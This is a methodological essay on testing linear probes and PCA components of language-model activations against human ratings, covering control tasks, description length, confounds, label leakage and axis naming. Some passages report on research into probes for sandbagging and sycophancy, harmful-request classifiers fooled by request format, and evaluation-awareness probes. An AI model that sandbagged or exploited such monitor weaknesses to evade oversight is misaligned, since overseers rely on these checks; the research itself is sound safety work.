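In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used a nested procedure to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance (ESG) topics. They trained a separate ridge probe on nearly every layer, then a second model to combine the layers' scores. In the inner loop, each layer's probe scored only sentences outside its training data, because otherwise the second model would have learned to give the most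 weight to the layers whose probes overfit most. They also rescaled the hidden states separately within each fold, using averages and spreads from only the training sentences.

Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a fixed prompt and chose the prompt's wording partly by cross-validated accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences they used for the final results. They acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic. In a comparison of seven wordings on governance, the accuracy of last-token probes varied by three to five percentage points.

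### Control tasks

Researchers who study grammar usually test probes on new sentences that contain many familiar words. A probe can then learn that "walk" is a verb without using anything about its role in the sentence, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise like this. They studied ELMo, a language model older than most transformers, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Their control task has four steps:

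1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Relabel the whole corpus, so that a word has its random tag wherever it appears.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which tag goes with which word.

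| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe is nearly as accurate on random tags, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is much more selective, though it still memorised enough to get 71% of the random tags right.

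With the right settings, shrinking the probe, penalising large weights and using fewer training sentences all made nonlinear probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, mostly didn't help. Standard methods against overfitting aim to close the gap between training and test accuracy, but this doesn't necessarily stop a probe from memorising tags, because memorised tags also work on test sentences that contain the same words.

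Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess the tag. On an untrained version of the network, the probe was almost as accurate as on the trained second layer (96.3%) but much less selective (20.6), so someone comparing only accuracy would conclude that training added almost nothing to that layer.

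To run a control task with human ratings, we give each word a random rating and repeat the test. If sentences with the same word appear in both training and test data, the probe's score on the random ratings shows how much it gains by memorising words. If we hold out whole words, the probe can't learn the random ratings of the test words, so its correlation will be near zero whatever its capacity. The control task then adds little to a permutation test.

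Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore just to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it's less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

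One solution is to shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning help it reach the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes beat their control. Researchers could shuffle sentence ratings within topics in the same way.

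The probe isn't always responsible for high accuracy on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the model. The method was right on 74.48% of random tags, less than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective method tested. Another comparison in the same study pointed to the opposite conclusion. Researchers usually interpret control tasks by assuming that only the probe can account for success on random labels. If so, the probe should do equally well on any hidden states, which researchers can check with an untrained network.

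High selectivity doesn't prove that a probe tracks the rated concept either, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. A probe for valence that actually tracked topic could be highly selective, because topic predicts the real ratings and not the random ones.

### How many bits do the labels cost?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn, not just how well the probe finally performs. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states predict the labels well, she needs to send very little. But Bob also needs the probe, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

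In the version that is easier to run, the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without any predictions, and both of them train the same probe on it. They use that probe to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, blocks that end at items $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, and a probe $p_i$ trained on the first $t_i$ items, the total is

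$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\left(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Suppose we compare two layers on 200 sentences with the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The figures are invented.

| Sentences | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 26–50 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 51–100 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
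| Total | 90 bits | 112.5 bits |

Both probes end up equally good, but the one on layer A needs fewer examples, so its code is shorter. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, directly counts the precision of the probe's weights toward the code length. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large nonlinear probe and found that description length separated real from random tags much better than accuracy did. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. On the next layer up, the description lengths were 470 and 85 kilobits. They also tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the designs, but description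 length was never shorter for the random tags.

Differences between trained and untrained networks were smaller. In a separate experiment on parts of speech, encoding the labels took 209 kilobits with ELMo's first layer and 273 with a version whose weights above the embeddings were random. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained network's second layer did slightly worse than the random network's under the variational code (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits) but better under the online code.

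A short code means that the labels follow a pattern the probe can learn easily, but it doesn't identify the pattern. If pleasant sentences in the data are always longer, a probe could need very few examples to learn to rate sentences by their length. For small sets of ratings, the length of the online code also depends on which items come first, so it makes sense to average it over several random orders.

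### Searching through layers and components

PCA doesn't use the ratings, so a principal component can't overfit them. A researcher can still overfit by calculating the correlation between the ratings and many components, then reporting the best. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, so ten components from each would give 460 candidates.

With 45 rated emotions, a single component chosen in advance needs a correlation of only about 0.3 to pass the usual 5% test. If the 460 candidates were independent, the strongest correlation among them would average about 0.47 by chance and would need to reach about 0.54 to pass the same test. But neighbouring layers have similar components, so there are effectively fewer than 460 independent candidates. If there were effectively 50, the strongest correlation would average about 0.37 by chance.

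In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the best layers' correlations with arousal were only 0.21 and 0.20 on Apertus's stories. If the lexicon covers about 160 of the 171 emotions, the best of 31 or 40 independent layers would reach almost 0.2 by chance. The correlations with valence are far too high to be explained by picking the best layer.

A common correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each $p$-value by the number of tests. For example, *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) applies it across all 20 combinations of four methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The correction is stricter than necessary when layers are similar. A permutation test that repeats the whole search on every shuffle accounts for this similarity.

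Fixing the layer and component before looking at the ratings, as Hollowell did, is simpler. But a fixed choice can miss a match, as two-thirds depth would have missed the one with valence in Gemma-4-E4B. Searching on one set of emotions and testing the best match on another avoids both problems. Someone could search with the 45 emotions in the 1977 ratings, then test the chosen component on the remaining emotions in Mohammad's lexicon (at least 116).

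### Random networks also allow linear decoding

If a probe accurately predicts ratings for items it wasn't trained on, its success isn't due to memorisation or luck, but this doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a classifier on a camera's photos, which wouldn't lead us to conclude that the camera had learned to classify images.

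Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why even a linear probe can succeed on a random network. Each number that such a network computes is some arbitrary curved function of the input. A weighted sum of enough arbitrary curves can approximate almost any smooth function, including the property we care about. For suitable random features, they prove that good weights exist with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of features $d$ satisfies

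$$d \ \ge\ \frac{k\,K^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

where $k$ is the number of properties, $K$ limits the size of the features, $R$ measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed squared error. Halving the allowed error doubles the number of features needed. The theorem guarantees that the weights exist, but finding them from 300 ratings may still be impossible.

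They propose three further tests. The first, reverse predictivity, swaps the roles of hidden states and ratings. We predict the whole hidden state from the rating and measure the share of its variance that the prediction accounts for:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h(y_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a network has 200 features with equal variance. Two are the properties we want, and the other 198 are unrelated to them. A probe recovers both properties perfectly, but they account for only 1% of the variance. Reverse predictivity is also limited because $k$ properties can't account for more variance than the first $k$ principal components.

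Spectral concentration measures how closely the properties line up with those leading components. For a single rating, it is the squared correlation between the rating and the first component, so Hollowell's correlation of 0.72 for valence gives a concentration of 0.52. A match with the first component is different evidence from an equally good match with a probe, because the probe's match could come from a direction with almost no variance. The last test, generalisation to new conditions, involves training the probe on one kind of input and testing it on another.

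Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests in a simulation with two known properties. They passed the properties through 256 fixed random waves, then through a small network with up to 1,024 features. They left one copy of the network random and trained another to report the two properties, with a penalty on large weights. At full width, a linear probe recovered the properties almost perfectly from both networks ($R^2$ near 1), but reverse predictivity was 0.99 for the trained network and about 0.2 for the random one. A third network, trained without the penalty, was just as easy to decode but had a reverse predictivity of 0.78.

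The other two tests were less decisive. The random network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with four features to 0.71 with 1,024, and its generalisation also caught up at large widths.

The tests on real models all used vision models. In drawings of people and animals, a linear probe recovered the figures' positions from DINOv3, an image model, with an $R^2$ of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the copy. The comparison with random networks also depends on the probe's penalty. The same fixed penalty reduced $R^2$ more for the untrained copy than for DINOv3, and choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the copy's $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.66. A badly chosen penalty for the baseline can therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

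On two of three standard image benchmarks, the pretrained networks were easier to decode than untrained ones but had lower reverse predictivity. Reverse predictivity is also low for properties that a network represents faithfully along a curve, or along directions with little variance. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the tests to work unchanged on language models but haven't tried them there. In ordinary text, hidden states have to represent topic, grammar and much else besides valence, so I expect valence to have low reverse predictivity even if its direction is well named.

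### Comparing a probe with simpler methods

A probe should also beat methods that don't use the model's internals. Hazenoot and colleagues included several in their ESG study, which has 2,000 sentences for each topic with yes-or-no labels from three experts. They tested four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The table gives each method's best accuracy.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
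|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Classifier on a separate embedding model | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 93.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuned specialist model | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

For governance, the probe is less than a percentage point better than counting words and word pairs, so vocabulary could explain most of its success. The gap is about six or seven points for the other two topics. Comparing the governance probe only with a weaker baseline would have hidden how small its advantage is. A dictionary of 16 governance terms had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.128, against 0.733 for the best probe.

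The models' own answers come from a subset of 500 test sentences, so the table isn't a strict comparison. When Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 other sentences and tested both methods on those 500, the probes did better for all four models and all three topics, by an average of 6.1 points. They conclude that the hidden states contain information that doesn't appear in the models' answers.

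A less interesting explanation is that the probe learned from 1,000 expert labels where the experts draw the line between governance and other topics, while the models had to answer from a definition. The word-count classifier had similar help, and it also did better than every model's own answer on social and governance topics. Giving the models some labelled examples before asking them would make the comparison fairer.

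Because the labels are binary, Hazenoot and colleagues couldn't test whether a higher score means that a sentence is more about the topic. Instead, they built ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many of the sentences were about the topic. With hidden states averaged over tokens, the probe's score had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of on-topic sentences. This is a good sign for scoring whole documents, but a probe that only made yes-or-no decisions about sentences could also achieve a high correlation. Testing the score of a single sentence would require graded human ratings.

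## How do labels and confounds leak into the test?

A probe may do well on held-out texts without having learned the concept. If the pleasant sentences are all longer, for example, it may have learned sentence length. Length is then a confound, a property that varies with the concept and could explain the match with human ratings instead. Label leakage is a broader term for information about the label that reaches the test by any route other than the concept itself.

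Labels and confounds commonly leak into the test in four ways. The text may contain the label's own words. The classes may differ in format, length or source. Near-copies of an item may appear in both the training and test sets. Finally, researchers may have used the ratings, or closely related labels, to build the direction.

### Words that give the label away

A direction built from stories about fear could track the word "afraid" instead of fear. Hollowell's stories avoid this by not naming the emotion. Prompts can also leak labels. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted some of their directions with a prompt that asks for a correct program before each correct one and an incorrect program before each faulty one. Because this prompt reveals the label, they never used it to choose a layer or test a direction.

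*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias in language models depend on text that gives the behaviour away, such as a system prompt that asks for it or a passage of reasoning that states it. When the researchers filtered out this text, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. The extra training may have caused some of that drop by changing how the models represent the behaviour, but filtering also lowered AUROC without any change to the model.

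Single words can also mislead a probe. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on hidden states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. They were more than 98% accurate on ordinary test data, but a simple method that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate too. High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond vocabulary.

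It's less obvious what counts as a leak for valence. "Funeral" is an unpleasant word and funerals are unpleasant events, so a direction that responds to the word isn't exactly wrong. It becomes a problem if the direction is said to track how pleasant the described event is. A sentence like "They called off the funeral because he turned out to be alive" would help test that claim, because it uses an unpleasant word to describe good news.

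### Format matters more than content

Wang and colleagues suspected that their classifiers had mostly learned what harmful requests look like. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions to change their form too. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. In the last two columns, the right answer is always "harmless".

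| Model | Original data | Harmless content, same form | Harmless content, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The classifiers flagged about three quarters of the harmless requests that had the form of harmful ones. Form and harm always went together in the training data, so training did not discourage the classifiers from relying on form. The result is therefore evidence about the training data and the classifiers, and the hidden states may still represent harmfulness along some other direction.

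Rewording is an easy test to run, but it changes several things at once. GPT-4o may have moved the requests closer to the style of the harmless training texts, so we can't tell from the recovery in the last column which feature of the form mattered. In a test against human ratings, people should also rate the new versions, since rewriting a sentence can make it more or less pleasant.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses rewritten prompts to study whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Benchmark questions usually have a structured layout, unlike most other messages. The researchers used a two-by-two set of prompts to partly separate layout and genre from purpose. Their probes responded overwhelmingly to benchmark layout and failed to generalise across free-form prompts, regardless of style.

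### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for three types of reasoning in the hidden states of Qwen3-14B. Deduction applies rules to reach a conclusion that must be true, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of observations. They used 250 tasks of each type, but each type came from a single benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. They deliberately followed common practice in reasoning research by doing this.

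All tasks used the same prompt template, and the probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The best layer was 32 of 40.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for type of reasoning | 100% | 33.3% by chance |
| Probe for source benchmark | 100% | 33.3% by chance |
| Probe for type, after removing source, option count and response length | about 33.5% | 33.3% by chance |
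| Written reasoning resembles the intended type | 42.5% | 33.3% by chance |
| Wrong answers corrected by steering | 40.0% | 31.7% with random directions |

The first two rows report the same result. Every deductive task is a LogiQA task, and the other categories match up in the same way, so the two probes have the same labels under different names. A permutation test on the first row gave $p < 0.0002$, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a confound.

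αNLI tasks have two answer options, while tasks from the other sources have four. Sahoo and colleagues report that option count alone predicts the reasoning type 33.3% of the time and call this partial separation, but 33.3% is chance. The figure also looks like a mistake, because a rule that answers "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would be right on 500 of the 750 tasks, or 66.7%. Option count can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, which was still almost perfect when Sahoo and colleagues used only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options.

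### Does removing the source remove the reasoning too?

The fall to 33.5% comes from residualising. We use a regression to predict each hidden state from the confounds $f_i$, and keep only what the regression can't predict:

$$r_i = h_i - \hat h(f_i)$$

We then train and test the probe on the residuals $r_i$. This works in one version of the four-sentence example from the first section, where the hidden state has a third number for length and each class contains one long and one short sentence. Regressing out length changes only the third number, so the direction for pleasantness does not change.

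In the other version, both pleasant sentences are the long ones. The regression then predicts (2, 1.5, 5) for them and (−2, −1.5, −5) for the unpleasant ones, which leaves these residuals:

| Sentence | Hidden state | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| My sister got the job. | (3, 1, 5) | (1, −0.5, 0) |
| The bread came out well. | (1, 2, 5) | (−1, 0.5, 0) |
| The bus was late again. | (−1, −2, −5) | (1, −0.5, 0) |
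| Our landlord kept the deposit. | (−3, −1, −5) | (−1, 0.5, 0) |

The sentences about the sister's new job and the late bus now have identical residuals. Regressing out length also removed everything that distinguished pleasant from unpleasant sentences.

The reasoning study is like the second version. Its confounds include the source benchmark, so the regression subtracts roughly the average hidden state of each benchmark. Since each type of reasoning comes from one benchmark, all three types then have the same average. If the class averages are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression has all its weights at zero, so the probe does no better than chance. This would happen even if Qwen3-14B represented the three types perfectly.

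Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they propose a follow-up that removes only option count and response length. This would remove less signal, but LogiQA and ARC also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, so a probe that still worked could be detecting the source benchmark. To separate reasoning type from source, we would need several benchmarks for each type or several types within one benchmark. The study shows that 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate representations for the three types, but the residuals don't establish its stronger conclusion that the separation comes entirely from format.

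The other two tests are also inconclusive. For the written reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues matched each of the model's solutions to the closest description of a type. They consider the 42.5% agreement only marginally above chance, and take this to mean that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But with hundreds of solutions, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so there is some difference between the types, which may again be a difference in subject matter.

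The last row of the table comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Sahoo and colleagues took tasks the model had got wrong and added the difference between the averages of two types. They compared this with 20 random directions of the same length, five of which corrected at least as many answers, so $p = (5+1)/(20+1) = 0.286$. The random controls are useful because, without them, the 40% of answers that the real direction corrected would look like an effect of that direction. The test used at most 15 tasks. If there were 15, the real direction corrected six and the random ones corrected between four and five on average, so the test could have missed even a fairly large effect.

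Residualising has other problems even when the confound varies within each class. A linear regression leaves behind any nonlinear effect of the confound, which a probe may still pick up. The regression also has to be fitted only on the training texts, or information about the test texts will leak into it. And if people really do find short, simple sentences more pleasant, removing the effect of length will remove part of what the ratings measure.

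### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, predicted the valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English words from features of Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rewrite each hidden state as a few active features out of many. They used five-fold cross-validation over words but did not mention keeping related words in the same fold, so "joy" could be a training word and "joyful" a test word. A flexible model can then predict the rating of "joyful" well by copying the rating of the most similar training word.

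They also trained models on English words and tested them on Chinese ones. Accuracy was lower, as expected for a harder test. This test has a similar problem because they used only words rated in both languages. Unless the split keeps each word with its translation, a model tested on a Chinese word may have been trained on the rating of its English translation.

Similar words tend to have similar ratings, so some of this success is legitimate. We could measure how much of it depends on near-copies by keeping each word family within a single fold. We could also predict each test word's rating by copying the rating of its nearest training word, and see whether the full model does better.

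Near-copies are much easier to identify in code. Ribeiro and colleagues made 27,928 faulty programs for one benchmark, about 25 for each task, by adding small errors to correct solutions. They split the data by task, so all the variants of a program fall on the same side of the split.

### Using emotion labels to find valence

An analysis is circular if the ratings used to test a direction also helped to choose or build it. The extreme case is training a probe on valence ratings and reporting the probe's correlation with those same ratings. Circularity is harder to judge when the direction comes from different labels that carry much of the same information.

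The main emotion map of Wu and colleagues is one of these. They started with 26 emotions, such as joy, fear and nostalgia, and collected thousands of associated words from a database of word associations. For Gemma, they represented each English word as a list of 8,249 feature values. They trained a neural network to compress these lists to three numbers, using the emotion labels to decide which words should end up close together. They then compared the three numbers with human ratings of valence and arousal, which were available for 7,178 of the 9,215 English words. All three dimensions correlated significantly with both ratings, and Wu and colleagues concluded that valence and arousal underpin the geometry of the model's emotion space.

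The network wasn't trained on valence ratings, so the test isn't strictly circular. But the emotion labels contain a lot of information about valence, since words for joy are mostly pleasant and words for fear mostly aren't. Training on the labels pulls the words for each emotion together. Wu and colleagues describe no held-out words for this step, so a powerful enough network could sort the words by memorising their labels.

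Suppose the network puts each emotion at a random position and packs its words tightly around it. If the emotion labels account for half the variance in valence, each dimension's correlation with valence will average about 0.11 in absolute value. With 7,178 words, a correlation of about 0.05 passes the significance test that Wu and colleagues used. Most random layouts would pass, so significance is very weak evidence here.

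A high correlation would be more informative. The labels show which words belong to joy and which to satisfaction, but not that joy is more like satisfaction than like fear. If pleasant emotions end up next to each other, at least part of that arrangement probably comes from the model, so I'd call the analysis partly circular. The size of the correlations could still be evidence about the model, but we would need to know how large they would be without the model's contribution.

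A better control than shuffling the ratings would replace each word's features with random numbers, keep the real emotion labels and repeat the whole procedure. Shuffling breaks the link between labels and ratings that causes the leak, so it can't measure the leak. We could also train the network on 20 emotions and calculate the correlations only for words from the other six. Wu and colleagues' second analysis, which predicts ratings of held-out words, is better evidence than the map, despite the near-copies.

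The same question applies to probes trained on sentiment or on positive and negative emotion, which people often test against valence ratings. These tests are still worth running on new texts, but success mostly shows that two sets of human judgements agree. PCA on unlabelled hidden states has much less of this problem, although the choice of texts can still bias it towards the expected result. For example, PCA on stories about 171 emotions is more likely to find a valence axis than PCA on ordinary web pages.

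### Matched pairs

Researchers can avoid a confound by writing texts that don't contain it, rather than removing it afterwards. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) developed a method for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

1. Take one to three consecutive sentences from an old book as a template, whatever they are about.
2. Have GPT-4o write one text with the concept and one without it, both following the template's structure.
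3. Have a separate GPT-4o prompt label both texts again, after checking it against at least 360 labels by people.
4. Keep the pair only if the two new labels are opposite.

Two sentences written from the same template can have much the same structure but different vocabulary. One template reads, "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. In the version with ambition, Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year. In the version without it, Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see this. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of the word embeddings, which ignores word order and context, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes on the last token's hidden state reached 91% in a middle layer and 92% in the final one, so most of their accuracy could come from word choice. The same kind of embedding baseline accounted for almost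 half of the valence match in Gemma 2.

Abdelwahab and colleagues show that averaging stops working in longer texts. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences involve ambition, the running average hardly changes at those sentences, while the last-token probe's output rises and falls in the right places. This is good evidence against a simple average, though the output of a probe that responded to recently read words would also rise and fall. They also point out that subtle patterns may still leak the labels, and that GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test texts. High accuracy on the test texts may therefore not carry over to texts written by people.

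Images can be matched more closely than text. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make street scenes that are identical except for one feature, such as whether a pedestrian is present. A probe therefore can't succeed by relying on the background. Linear probes on six small vision-language models could detect whether an object was there, but they generally found no direction in the hidden states for which way it was facing. The pleasantness of a sentence can't be isolated like this, because changing it always means changing the words.

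Matching can also make the task too narrow. For code, Ribeiro and colleagues paired correct programs with versions that differ only in one small error. They also had another model rewrite the faulty programs and kept those that still failed in the same way, so that the label couldn't be inferred from style. On one benchmark, BigCodeBench, the resulting directions separated new pairs of this kind very well, but they didn't carry over to picking the correct program from four ordinary attempts. A direction for valence based on minimal edits, such as changing "won" to "lost", might also fail on natural text.

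### A second dataset for the same concept

A direction that tracks the concept should also work on a second dataset, where a confound in the first may be absent. Wang and colleagues tested their classifiers for harmful requests on other datasets. In Gemma-3-27b, a classifier trained on one collection was 99.4% accurate on new requests from that collection, but it detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and only 1.2% of those in AdvBench.

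A drop like this can make the classifier look worse than it is. If all the scores are lower in the new dataset, every request may fall below the old threshold even though the harmful ones still rank highest. AUROC would show whether the harmful requests still rank above the harmless ones. Here they probably don't, since the same classifier flagged about 10% of the harmless requests in another new dataset, Dolly.

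A direction can also transfer to one dataset but not another. The table shows results from Ribeiro and colleagues on how often a difference-of-means direction picks the correct program out of four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. MBPP+ is a separate set of programming tasks, and a language model generated the synthetic tasks.

| Tested on | Model | Direction from the same benchmark | From MBPP+ | From synthetic tasks |
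|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 73.5% | 36.3% | 24.6% |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 74.8% | 41.1% | 28.4% |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 64.6% | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 65.4% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Each benchmark uses hidden states from the position that works better for it. On HumanEval, most of the accuracy remains after the change of source, and in OpenCoder it increases. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely on external software libraries, the same method loses most or all of its advantage over guessing.

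When a direction fails to transfer to a second dataset, the cause may be a confound, or the two datasets may use different versions of the concept. For example, one set of emotion ratings may be for the writer and the other for the reader. Successful transfer doesn't rule out a confound either, because the two datasets can share one. Radwan and colleagues found that a direction from nine short stories separates positive from negative movie reviews. These datasets are different enough to rule out most quirks of format as the explanation, but the direction could still be tracking emotional vocabulary that they share.

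### Comparing probes trained on different data

We can also train one probe on each dataset and measure the cosine between the two probes' directions. If both probes track valence, the cosine should be high even though the texts have different confounds. A cosine merely above zero isn't enough to show this, because directions for related concepts often overlap.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used this approach on a vision model, ResNet50, with 148 concepts such as horse, dog and car. For each concept, they first trained a standard probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the concept, such as pictures without a horse that it labelled "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative images, so none of its training images contained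 the concept.

The second probes still detected the real concepts with 74% average accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from things that tend to appear with the concept.

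That may be right, but their design also has a leak. They trained the first probe on images with horses, then used its scores to select the images for the second. Any set of images that score high on the first direction will tend to produce a second direction that resembles it, whether the first tracks horses or fields. The cosine of 0.62 and the accuracy of 74% therefore probably overstate the role of confounds. If people instead picked images of fields and fences without horses, the second probe would depend only on the background, and its accuracy would show more directly how well the background predicts the label.

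## What justifies the name given to a component?

A component's name is justified if it fits the scores better than the other names someone could reasonably have chosen. A high correlation with ratings of one concept doesn't show this, because ratings of different concepts correlate with each other. For example, a component that tracks kindness or approval will also match valence ratings fairly well.

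PCA does not determine what a component should be called, because the directions of greatest variance need not match any concept that people have a word for. Researchers choose the name afterwards, often by looking at the texts with the highest and lowest scores. For example, the second component that Kozlowski and colleagues found in Gemma runs from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", which a reader could call intensity, excitement or flavour.

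*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) requires the representation of a concept to be exclusive, with nothing unrelated to the concept, and complete, with everything relevant to it. A component's name can be wrong because the component fails either requirement. A component called "valence" isn't exclusive if it also rises with politeness, and it isn't complete if it separates happy from sad family events but ignores the pleasantness of food.

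### Rotating the axes

Suppose four emotions have these scores on two components. The last two columns give their scores after we turn both axes by 45 degrees.

| Emotion | First axis | Second axis | First axis, rotated | Second axis, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Calm | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Sad | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Afraid | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The original axes look like valence and arousal. The rotated ones run from sad to excited and from afraid to calm, so we might call them "enthusiasm" and "security". Both pairs of axes describe the four emotions perfectly, and the variance along every axis is 1, so either pair is a valid PCA solution.

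In real data the variances usually differ, and PCA then returns one particular pair of axes. If the variances along them are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the variances after a rotation by an angle $\theta$ are

$$\lambda_1\cos^2\theta + \lambda_2\sin^2\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_1\sin^2\theta + \lambda_2\cos^2\theta$$

which always add up to $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. The first two components of Gemma 2 27B's emotion vectors account for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, or 40.1% together. Rotated by 45 degrees, they would account for about 20% each and still 40.1% together. PCA picks the pair with the most unequal split. That is a convenient rule for summarising data, but it has no obvious connection to which axes deserve names. The choice of axes is also unstable when two variances are nearly equal, as with arousal in Gemma.

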